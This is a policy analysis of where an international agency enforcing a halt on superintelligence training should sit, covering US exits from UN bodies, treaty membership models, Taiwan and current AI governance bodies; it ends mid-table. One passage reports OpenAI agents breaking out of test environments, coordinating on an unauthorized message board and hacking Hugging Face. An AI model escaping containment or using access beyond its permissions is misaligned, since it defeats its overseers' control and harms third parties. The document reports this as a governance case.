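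The United States has at some point left five of the bodies that are now the UN's fifteen specialized agencies: the ILO, UNESCO, UNIDO, the WHO and the tourism organization, which became a specialized agency only after the United States left. That one-third share is high, probably about twice the rate for the other organizations it has joined. The United States belongs to about 90 formal organizations, most of them outside the UN, so a higher count of withdrawals from non-UN bodies would not show that UN agencies are safer. With so few cases, the exit rates are weak evidence, but they favour the critics of placing the agency inside the UN.

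The United States had not left the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, which are also specialized agencies, when it drew up its January 2026 list. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States has the largest vote in the World Bank, hosts its headquarters and has an outsized role in choosing the bank's president. In the five agencies the United States left, every member has one vote, so governments that paid very little could outvote it. A halt agency could be a specialized agency with weighted votes, though this would make it less independent of Washington.

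### The 66 bodies

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organization to which the United States belonged (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). The resulting withdrawal order of 7 January 2026 listed 31 UN bodies and 35 other organizations, so slightly more than half of the 66 were outside the UN.

None of the 31 UN bodies on the list was a specialized agency. Four were regional economic commissions, and some, such as the UN University, have no member states, so a state cannot formally leave them. The non-UN list was mostly forums, coalitions and funds, with only a handful of formal organizations, including those for tropical timber and for lead and zinc. The IAEA was on neither list, and in November 2026 the United States was still pressing Iran at the agency's Board.

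The order could take effect quickly for many of the UN bodies, because it defined leaving them as ending American participation and funding. Leaving a treaty takes longer. The UN climate convention, also on the list, requires a year's notice, so the United States will remain a party until at least January 2027. A later president could rejoin many of these bodies, and the United States could still cancel some of the exits before they take effect. It did this with the postal union, which it had threatened to leave over postal rates that favoured China, after the members agreed to change the rates.

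### When the largest payer stops paying

The WHO received about $1.28 billion from the United States over 2022 and 2023, more than from any other government. After the second American notice of withdrawal, its members cut the planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and agreed to raise their assessed contributions by 20%. In November 2025 the WHO expected to lose 2,371 of its 9,401 posts by June 2026. Yet the remaining members adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, which they might not have managed with the United States taking part.

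A state can do similar damage without leaving, by not paying its dues. At the end of 2025, unpaid dues to the UN's regular budget stood at a record $1.57 billion, most of it owed by the United States. Secretary-General Guterres warned in January 2026 that the UN could run out of cash by July. The UN also had to credit unspent money back to its members, including money it had never received, which made the shortage worse. The General Assembly had already approved cutting the 2026 budget to $3.45 billion and eliminating about 2,900 posts. The UN was still operating in November, but with little capacity for new work.

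The penalty for not paying is mild. A member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes two full years of contributions, but it keeps its seat and any Security Council veto.

This shortage would not directly affect a specialized agency or an autonomous treaty organization, but a subsidiary organ funded from the UN's regular budget would be exposed to it from its first day.

UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left, and responded by cutting staff and reorganizing. Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. Some of this support did not last. Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries, including France and Denmark, had followed by 2017, though UNIDO still exists.

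Being a UN agency can put American funding at risk, because US laws of 1990 and 1994 bar funding for UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member. UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011 and immediately lost American funding, which had covered 22% of its regular budget. The United States didn't leave UNESCO until seven years later, and Congress eventually passed a waiver so that it could rejoin. The United States kept paying the OPCW after Palestine joined in 2018, probably in part because the OPCW is less closely tied to the UN. A halt agency meant to include every country would be safer with an agreement like the OPCW's than with specialized agency status.

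The two-country council proposed by Scher and colleagues would depend even more on American money. If the two members split the regular budget equally, an American exit would remove half of it, compared with about 22% under a scale like the UN's.

### The removal of José Bustani

A government can also stay in an organization and push out its head. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General, and its members had reappointed him unanimously in 2000. Early in 2002 the United States accused him of bad management and demanded that he resign. Bustani and his supporters believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, since inspections there would have complicated the American case for war.

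The United States first asked the OPCW's Executive Council to vote no confidence in Bustani, the organization's head, but the motion failed. It then got a special session of all members called in April 2002, amid the threat that it would withhold its contributions. The members dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. In July 2003 the ILO's administrative tribunal, which hears staff cases from many organizations, ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation. By then the OPCW had a new head and the United States had invaded Iraq.

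The OPCW's autonomy from the UN did not protect Bustani, but a UN post might not have protected him either. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whom the other fourteen members of the Security Council supported. US opposition does not always succeed, however. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, who had doubted its claims about Iraq, but it found little support and dropped its objection.

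Fewer than half of the 98 states taking part voted to remove Bustani, but this was enough because the OPCW required two-thirds of the votes cast and did not count abstentions. A halt treaty could require both a vote by two-thirds of all members and a ruling by an independent panel that the agency's Director-General had committed serious misconduct.

### Would the United States leave a UN halt agency?

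The claim that the United States would leave a UN agency is plausible under the present administration, which also opposes global governance of AI. This is a serious objection if the agency has to open soon, because a government that is leaving UNESCO may refuse to sign any agreement tied to the UN. The claim is weaker for later decades, since American policy towards the UN has changed with nearly every change of party since 2017.

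The usual reply is that the United States also leaves agreements outside the UN system. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. None was run by a UN agency, although the Security Council had endorsed the Iran deal.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty resemble an AI halt much more than UNESCO does. The United States helped design both for its own security, and each lasted about thirty years. It left the ABM Treaty because it wanted defences that the treaty banned. It left the INF Treaty because it concluded that Russia was cheating, and it also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. An AI halt could fail for any of these reasons, whether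 its agency was inside or outside the United Nations system.

There is little evidence on whether the United States would leave an inspectorate that it designed for its own security, which is the case that matters most. The closest precedent is the IAEA. In September 1982 the American delegation walked out after the agency's General Conference rejected Israel's credentials, and the United States suspended its participation. It returned within months, once the agency had confirmed that Israel was still a full member, but it stayed out of UNESCO for almost nineteen years after its first exit. This suggests that the United States is slower to give up a body that monitors its rivals' weapons, though the IAEA episode is a single case from the Cold War.

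A UN tie probably adds some risk that the United States will refuse to join, leave its dues unpaid or withdraw, and specialized agency status adds more risk than an agreement like the OPCW's. The evidence doesn't show that the United States would stay in an agency outside the UN, and being outside the UN wouldn't help the agency survive an American exit. The other members could replace American funding, but they could not inspect data centres in Texas without American consent, and China would have little reason to keep participating.

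### Making exit slower and more costly

A long notice period gives other members time to negotiate and governments time to change. The WHO's one-year notice period kept the United States in after it gave notice in 2020, because an election fell within that year. It did not do so after the 2025 notice, because the same president was still in office when the year ended. Only a period of more than four years would always include a presidential election, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that. Two years seems more realistic, with a faster exit if the agency has found another party in serious breach. Inspections and limits on training would have to continue throughout the notice period. Debre and Dijkstra found that withdrawal clauses had no effect on whether organizations survived, but they recorded only whether a treaty had such a clause, not how much notice it required.

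Funding is easier to protect. If inspections cost €60 million a year, as in the earlier estimate for 300 people, an endowment of €1.5 billion, much less than the cost of a large AI data centre, would cover them at a 4% annual return. An endowment partly funds the UN University, which is one reason its place on the American list matters little. The founders could also cap any one state's share at, say, 10%, so that one exit would leave a gap of at most €6 million a year. UNESCO had spread its funding enough by 2025 that the United States provided only about 8% of its total budget. With an endowment, however, members lose a means of disciplining a badly run agency.

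Domestic law can slow a president who wants to leave a treaty. Since December 2023, an American statute has barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could attach the same condition to a halt treaty, although no court has tested whether such a condition binds the president.

The risk of losing access to advanced chips would be the strongest deterrent to leaving for most countries. It would deter the United States less, because US companies design most of those chips. Those companies still depend on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands, so a treaty could in principle require all three to stop supplying any state that left. It is doubtful that they would do this to their main military ally. If the United States left, however, it could not avoid freeing China to resume training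 too.

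## Universal membership or a club: models and comparable regimes

A halt with only two members is risky, because either could end it by leaving. Starting with 190 members is risky for a different reason, because governments that want weak limits would help write them. Models of treaty membership and the record of four comparable regimes suggest that a halt should eventually bind every country, but that only a few countries need a vote on the training limit at the start.

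### Five states and one limit

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) makes the case for starting with a small membership. In its model, members vote on a single policy that applies to all of them, so each reluctant state that joins pulls that policy towards weaker cooperation. A few committed states can agree on a stricter policy and admit others as they become willing to accept it.

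Suppose states A, B, C, D and E prefer training limits of 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP respectively, and members must share one limit. A majority vote leads to the middle limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. If everyone has to agree, and no state accepts a stricter limit than it prefers, the result is the loosest limit, 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Members | Limit by majority | Limit if all must agree | Largest run anywhere, if all must agree |
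|---|---|---|---|
| All five from the start | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| A, B and C | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶, by E |
| A, B and C, joined later by D and E on the existing terms | 10²³, then 10²⁴ after a new vote | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |

When all members must agree, starting with a small group produces a limit a hundred times stricter than starting with universal membership. But the limit does little good until D and E join, and they would need a reason to, such as access to chips. After they joined, A, B or C could veto any increase. Under majority voting, D and E could side with C and raise the limit.

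E could also use its veto to block a cut to the limit, even if better training methods made training with 10²⁴ FLOP too dangerous. A halt treaty could let a majority tighten the limit while requiring consensus to loosen it. E would be less willing to join on those terms, and might demand a floor below which the limit could not fall without its consent.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objected that many treaties let members take on different duties. In his model, one state proposes a separate target for each of the others and offers each just enough to make it sign and comply. His numerical example has four states that would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth that would emit two, for a total of six. A treaty among all five cuts the total to about 2.2, of which the fifth state emits 1.34. If the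 four leave the fifth out, the total is about 3.5. The four states' combined emissions are then about 1.5 rather than 0.8, because they no longer make deeper cuts in return for the fifth state's restraint.

The model makes inclusion look easier than it is. The fifth state would be better off staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts, but it signs because any invited state can block the whole treaty for that round by refusing. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation.

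Separate targets would also fail for the central rule of a halt. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP were enough to produce superintelligence, persuading E to come down from 10²⁶ to two-thirds of that would achieve nothing. The compute ceiling has to be the same for everyone, so the trade-off that worried Downs and his co-authors applies to it. Members could still pay different dues, receive different help and have different deadlines for registering small clusters.

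Data on real treaties are somewhat more encouraging about membership. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with more specific duties had fewer ratifications, but monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. Treaties that offered assistance or procedures for settling disputes attracted more members. The sample leaves out treaties that governments never concluded, and few environmental treaties provide for inspections of valuable industrial sites at a day's notice.

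Adding members can weaken an agreement that was effective at first. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, by Bearce and Eldredge, examines whether this happened to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to Eldredge, both became less effective at promoting trade as they gained members, because they made decisions by consensus. Any member could block a ruling under the GATT, and any member can block appointments to the WTO's appeals body. A halt agency that gave every new member a veto over enforcement would risk the same problem.

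### One outsider can defeat a halt

A halt on superintelligence fails for everyone if even one country builds it, whereas most treaties can tolerate a few outsiders. One small country that keeps polluting, for example, makes the air only slightly dirtier.

Even a small risk from each outsider adds up over decades. Suppose each technically capable state outside the halt had a 1% chance per year of building a superintelligence. Over thirty years, the halt would have a 26% chance of failing with one such state outside it, and a 60% chance with three. The 1% is invented, and an embargo or sabotage could lower the risk, but a halt that left several capable states alone would probably not last.

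This argument supports binding every country much more strongly than it supports giving every country a vote. Inspectors can check a data centre equally well whether or not its government sits on the council. Under the UN Charter, Security Council decisions already bind countries that have no vote on them. However, countries without votes may be less willing to join, so the founders would have to offer them something else.

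Universal membership can also come in stages. A country with no large cluster poses little danger in the first year. Countries that have large clusters, or that make chips and chip-making machines, need to join at or near the start.

### How four regimes treated outsiders

The NPT and the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, were meant to include every country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, and FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, are clubs.

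| Regime | Reach | Strictness | Pressure on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | About 190 states | Ban on nuclear weapons for all but five members | Little beyond conditions on nuclear exports |
| Montreal Protocol | Every UN member | Phase-out, with later deadlines for poorer countries | Trade bans |
| NSG | 48 governments | Detailed export rules, not legally binding | No major nuclear sales without full inspections, with an exemption for India |
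| FATF | About 40 members; some 200 countries and territories through regional bodies | Detailed standards, not legally binding | Public lists that put off banks and investors |

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn, and no country has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from CSIS, a Washington research organization.

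That record may overstate the treaty's effect. Governments that wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out, so members would look better behaved than outsiders even if the treaty did nothing. CSIS's companion article, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that studies have reached varied results and discusses whether statistics can isolate the effect at all.

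The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. From 1992 its members refused most nuclear sales to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to IAEA inspection, which India would not do. In 2008 the group's 46 member governments exempted India under pressure from the United States. Nuclear policy experts widely saw the decision as damaging to the credibility of the non-proliferation regime, according to Carnegie Endowment's *NSG Membership* (2011). India kept its weapons but agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection.

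Export controls therefore won some access to India's reactors, but only very late and without requiring India to disarm. Research on the group's effect on outsiders in general is indirect. Some of the studies that CSIS cites examine whether sharing sensitive technology contributes to proliferation, which is relevant to the case for export controls but not to the group's own record. The Indian exemption is a bad precedent for a halt, because a strategically important country could refuse to comply and hope that Washington or Beijing would eventually let it have chips anyway.

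**The Montreal Protocol** put the most direct pressure on outsiders. *Article 4* required members to ban imports of ozone-depleting chemicals from any "State not party" within a year of the protocol taking effect. Members later had to ban exports of the chemicals to those states, as well as imports of products that contained the main chemicals, such as refrigerators. Under the amended text published by UNEP, an outsider could avoid the bans by showing that it complied with the protocol anyway.

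Possible trade restrictions gave South Korea a reason to join the Montreal Protocol, which it did in 1992. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the country could probably have become self-sufficient in the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol controlled. Its factories supplied 36% of domestic demand in 1989 and 52% in 1990. But South Korea had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the protocol left open the possibility that members would ban imports from non-members of goods made with the chemicals.

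After India and China insisted on financial help, members created a fund with $160 million for 1991–93 and added $80 million to cover those two countries. Membership then rose quickly, reaching 163 countries by 1997. Each new member also shrank the market left to outsiders. The OECD thinks the effects of the trade bans and the money cannot be separated. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that trade liberalization was associated with faster ratification of the protocol's amendments. This is consistent with trade having an effect, but does not establish its size.

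A halt could apply much of this to chips. It could also use the protocol's method for tightening rules. Once members agree to speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, the change binds all of them after six months, without new ratifications.

Other parts of the protocol would not carry over. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and between 1986 and 1994 China's use of the main chemicals nearly doubled while India's almost tripled. The ozone layer could recover from that, but a ten-year exemption for large training runs would defeat a halt. In 1993 the members also gave up on banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, because traces were too hard or too expensive to detect. Customs officers would find it even harder to tell whether a banned model had written a piece of imported software.

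**FATF** puts pressure on countries through public embarrassment and through banks. It named 15 uncooperative countries and territories in June 2000, including Israel and Russia, and eight more in 2001. By October 2006 it had removed all 23 from the list, after they changed their laws. Russia became a full member three years after it was listed.

Julia Morse, a political scientist, found that countries on FATF's later lists criminalized terrorist financing sooner than unlisted countries, largely because of market pressure. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the "grey list" reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. But passing a law is easier than enforcing it, and Iran and North Korea have stayed on the blacklist for years. A halt agency could publish a similar list of countries with undeclared clusters, so that chip sellers, cloud companies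 and insurers would avoid those countries. The list would have the least effect on governments that have already adapted to sanctions.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most important place for a halt to cover, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, mostly on the island. An agency that could not count chips there would have to look for them after they had been shipped around the world.

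Taiwan has no UN seat because of General Assembly resolution 2758, adopted in October 1971. The resolution recognized the representatives of the People's Republic as China's only legitimate representatives. Chiang Kai-shek's government had fled to Taiwan in 1949, and the resolution expelled his representatives from the UN and "all the organizations related to it". The text does not mention Taiwan by name. Beijing says the resolution confirmed Taiwan as part of China, while the United States says it settled only who represents China. The UN Secretariat treats Taiwan as a province of China.

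The IAEA's board recognized the People's Republic that December, which ended Taiwan's membership of the agency. Inspections continued under an agreement between the IAEA, the government in Taiwan and the United States that had taken effect a few days earlier. The United States supplied nuclear fuel and equipment to Taiwan and could insist on inspections in return. It kept the arrangement after it switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979.

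Despite the inspections, Taiwan worked secretly towards a nuclear weapon until 1988, when a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected and the United States forced the programme to close. American leverage mattered at least as much as the inspections in securing Taiwan's compliance.

The United States would have similar leverage over chips because American companies design them and because it is Taiwan's main arms supplier. A new three-way agreement could let the agency count chips as they leave the factories and inspect Taiwan's own data centres. Beijing might object to signing a new agreement that treats Taiwan as a separate party, although it would also want those chips counted. Taiwan would surely refuse inspectors from mainland China, so the inspectors should come from other countries. The agreement would also have to keep factory secrets out of the agency's reports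 to Beijing, which conflicts with the unfiltered sharing in the MIRI draft.

The Montreal Protocol offers an even quieter method. In a British government file transcribed as *Montreal Protocol* (1993), officials sought European agreement that Taiwan was not subject to the trade bans, and wanted European law to keep the protocol's words "State not party" rather than "non-parties". They apparently reasoned that Taiwan could not be a "State not party" because they did not recognize it as a state. A letter in *Montreal Protocol*, from the same series, calls this reading "expedient" and explains that it gave Taiwan no rights or duties. Members could still restrict trade if Taiwan did not follow the rules. Taiwan phased out the chemicals under its own laws, as *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2024) describes. This arrangement was good enough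 for refrigerants, but other governments would also want inspectors for AI chips.

The agency's placement affects what Taiwan could join, but it has less effect on whether inspectors could go there:

- **In a specialized agency,** Taiwan could not realistically be a member. It attended the WHO's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, then lost its invitation when relations with Beijing worsened. Inspections would need a side agreement.
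- **In an autonomous treaty organization,** the treaty could in principle admit territories as well as states. If the organization had a UN tie, its staff would probably follow resolution 2758, but it could copy the IAEA's three-way arrangement.
- **In a club,** Taiwan could join as an economy. It entered the WTO in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and it belongs to FATF's Asia-Pacific regional body as "Chinese Taipei".

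This flexibility is a fair argument for a club over a UN body, but a weaker one than it seems, because a club that ran a halt would include China. With a veto on the council, Beijing could exclude Taiwan from the club as easily as it does from the WHO.

### The objection to a US–China club

Governments in Africa or Latin America might reasonably ask who gave a US–China council the right to approve their companies' training runs. Superintelligence would endanger their citizens too, and most countries had no part in the earlier AI initiatives that the UN's advisory body counted.

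India rejected the NPT partly because it let five countries keep weapons that it denied to everyone else, and Indian officials called this "nuclear apartheid". A halt would be fairer in one respect, since its ceiling would also bind the United States and China. But those two countries already have the best models and most of the chips, so a freeze would be easier for them to accept than for countries that are behind.

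Adding members to the council might not help much. Scher and colleagues expect that it could admit states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". That description seems to fit Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply chips or the machines to make them, well before Brazil or Nigeria.

Defenders of a club can point to its speed, which justifies a small council in an emergency but is a much weaker reason to keep it small for decades.

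**Shared benefits** would answer part of the objection. The council that Scher and colleagues propose could presumably withdraw its offer of AI infrastructure later. The ozone fund is more dependable because richer members have to contribute according to the UN's scale of assessments. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest, and a contested decision needs two-thirds of each group. Poorer countries can therefore block spending they dislike, but they can't veto limits on the chemicals. A halt agency could use the same voting rule for a fund that pays for computing, medical AI and technical training.

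**Seats by region** would give other countries a share of the power as well as the money. Elected members could vote on the budget, on inspections outside the United States and China, and on tightening the training limit, while any loosening would still need both countries' consent. The two would probably resist giving other countries a say over the limit, but they might accept it after a fixed period, such as five years, if the original treaty set the date.

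**Open accession** would stop the founders from choosing members for political reasons. The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* argues that the NSG should admit members on transparent, technical criteria rather than "geopolitical favouritism". The exemption for India makes that complaint understandable. Under a halt treaty with open accession, any government that registered its chips, accepted inspections and passed the necessary laws would become a member without a vote by the founders. China would probably want an exception for Taiwan, which is another reason to settle Taiwan's side agreement before the treaty opens to everyone else.

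## How governments are placing AI bodies now

Since August 2025, governments have created two AI bodies inside the UN and signed a treaty for another in Shanghai. The United States and China have also agreed to set up an emergency channel between them. None of these can stop a training run, so they are only indirect evidence about where to place a halt agency. But they show where governments put an AI body when they are free to choose, and the two leading AI powers have chosen very differently.

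### A scientific panel and a yearly meeting

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a single resolution, which it adopted without a vote and which no government had to ratify. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly assessment of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Their findings are supposed to be relevant to policy without being prescriptive, so the panel could report that very large training runs are dangerous but could not tell governments to ban them. The dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and others exchange views. Both bodies are limited to non-military AI, which would be an awkward limit for a halt because a military laboratory could also build superintelligence.

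The panel has worked fairly quickly. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report with Guterres before the first dialogue, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. By late September the panel had also published a brief on a July incident, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026). AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

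Publishing an account of an incident within about two months is fast for a UN body. But the panel has no right to enter a data centre or demand a company's logs, so it depends on what companies and outside researchers disclose. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts of this incident, but a developer secretly training a banned model would publish nothing.

The United States let the resolution pass but has since turned against the panel. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not block the appointments, which shows an advantage of putting a body inside the UN. American opposition is only a nuisance to a panel that reads research papers, but it would severely weaken an inspectorate.

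### The Security Council's meetings on AI

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. South Korea's president chaired an open debate in September 2025, and Guterres and Bengio spoke at it, the Arms Control Association reported. Council members held an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*.

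France then convened a ministerial briefing on 23 September 2026, the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise in cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to get, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. The Council would have to accept some version of this argument for a halt agency's referrals to lead to sanctions. It would probably be easier to persuade the Council to act on AI that helps people make biological weapons than on a training run whose danger is still a forecast.

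The speakers from outside government asked for different things:

- Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI. He also rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, telling the Council that they could slow down if they chose, according to Stanciuc.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)).
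- Sam Altman of OpenAI was less specific. He said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and would need international cooperation, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

None of this amounts to a halt, although Bengio's licences could become one if the licensing body refused to issue any. Amodei's request for verification is closest to what a halt agency would do. But inspectors who could establish what a model can do would be useful under ordinary regulation as well as under a halt, so the request is not evidence that Anthropic supports a ban.

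Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", as ABC News reported. In the same speech he warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, in a speech to the General Assembly, President Trump had dismissed international efforts to control AI as a "globalist scheme" that his government would not accept, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Kratsios had earlier said in New Delhi that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, as Common Dreams reported.

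This position is consistent, but it belongs to one administration. Under President Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024, and brought AI to the Security Council that December.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was friendlier to the UN. He wanted it to be the "main channel" for governing AI, with a bigger say for developing countries, and hoped for an early global framework with broad support, according to the state news agency Xinhua. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address AI's risks, and for humans to keep the final decision in military uses. He also objected to exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and defended every country's right to choose its own AI products.

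Some of that was aimed at American export controls. On 24 November Fu again asked the Council to support the UN as the main channel, and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). A halt would require the most intrusive technological barrier ever agreed. China might accept that if the same rules applied to everyone, but nothing in its speeches on AI suggests it has considered this.

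The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That is probably about right, but not opposing oversight is a weaker position than supporting inspections.

### The organization in Shanghai

China has meanwhile founded its own AI organization outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders that November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

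The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. The Chinese business newspaper National Business Daily (2026) reported that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of July. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, equal to about a fifth of the UN's membership. The United States is not among them, and no member except China is close to the frontier of AI.

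China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). According to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai (2026), China was the first country to ratify it, and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was still talking about preparations to set up the organization. The agreement had therefore almost certainly not entered into force by then.

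WAICO's tie to the UN is mostly symbolic. Its members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing, but WAICO has no relationship agreement with the UN. The promise does not oblige WAICO to report to the General Assembly or notify the Security Council of anything. WAICO could still negotiate an agreement later, as the OPCW did after it opened.

WAICO is good evidence that a major power can get a few dozen governments to sign an AI treaty within a year if it drafts the text and offers to host the organization. It is much weaker evidence that governments would accept an inspectorate. Guo said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, which most governments would like to receive. A halt agency would ask the same governments to open their data centres to inspectors and give up a technology they hope to profit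 from.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced their own arrangement on 25 and 26 September 2026, after Xi spent three days in Washington. It consists of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. American and Chinese teams had already discussed AI that month during their trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

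The White House and China's State Council published nearly the same text, but the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the State Council an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American name is misleading because the Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence". The two countries have not agreed to discuss superintelligence as the halt treaties define it, let alone to stop anyone from building it.

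Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), which said the next talks were due on 17 November. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American hospital network, Beijing could use the channel to tell Washington that the attack was an accident, but nothing published so far would require it to do so or to let Americans examine the agents.

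The arrangement is still the closest existing match to the two-country council that Scher and colleagues propose. It is bilateral and outside the UN, and both governments joined it willingly, which is not true of the UN panel or WAICO. The Cold War precedent is mildly encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than seven weeks later. But the first limits on long-range missiles took another nine years, and both countries kept building missiles throughout. A hotline helps rivals who expect to keep competing, as both governments now seem to.

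### Coalitions, companies and a deadline

Other governments have started to organize without either of them. On 21 September, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body for AI. Hallas (2026) noted in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the United States stayed out and that the idea resembled a proposal by Anthropic. Chesterman and Hall recommend roughly this route for an agency that collects evidence and sets standards.

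The coalition may have significant leverage even though it has no AI giants. For example, the German company Zeiss makes the optics for the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. But using that leverage against the United States would be a much bigger step than signing a joint call, and the coalition's twenty members have given no sign of wanting to do so.

Britain plans to work through the G20, a group of large economies that already includes both leading countries. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 has no treaty, inspectors or power to bind anyone, so it would be better suited to an early political agreement than to verification.

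The United States has preferred to deal with companies. On 29 September, six days after Kratsios spoke at the Security Council, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. Its commitments are voluntary, and China would have little reason to rely on them because an American company could drop one without breaking any agreement with Beijing.

In September, Guterres asked governments to work towards something broader, an AI risk management framework backed by independent oversight. By late November he wanted a globally inclusive framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will be in office for nearly all of that year. "Framework" could also mean many things, and the best-known AI risk management framework, an American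 document from 2023, is entirely voluntary.

| Body or arrangement | Placement | Who takes part | Binding duties | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
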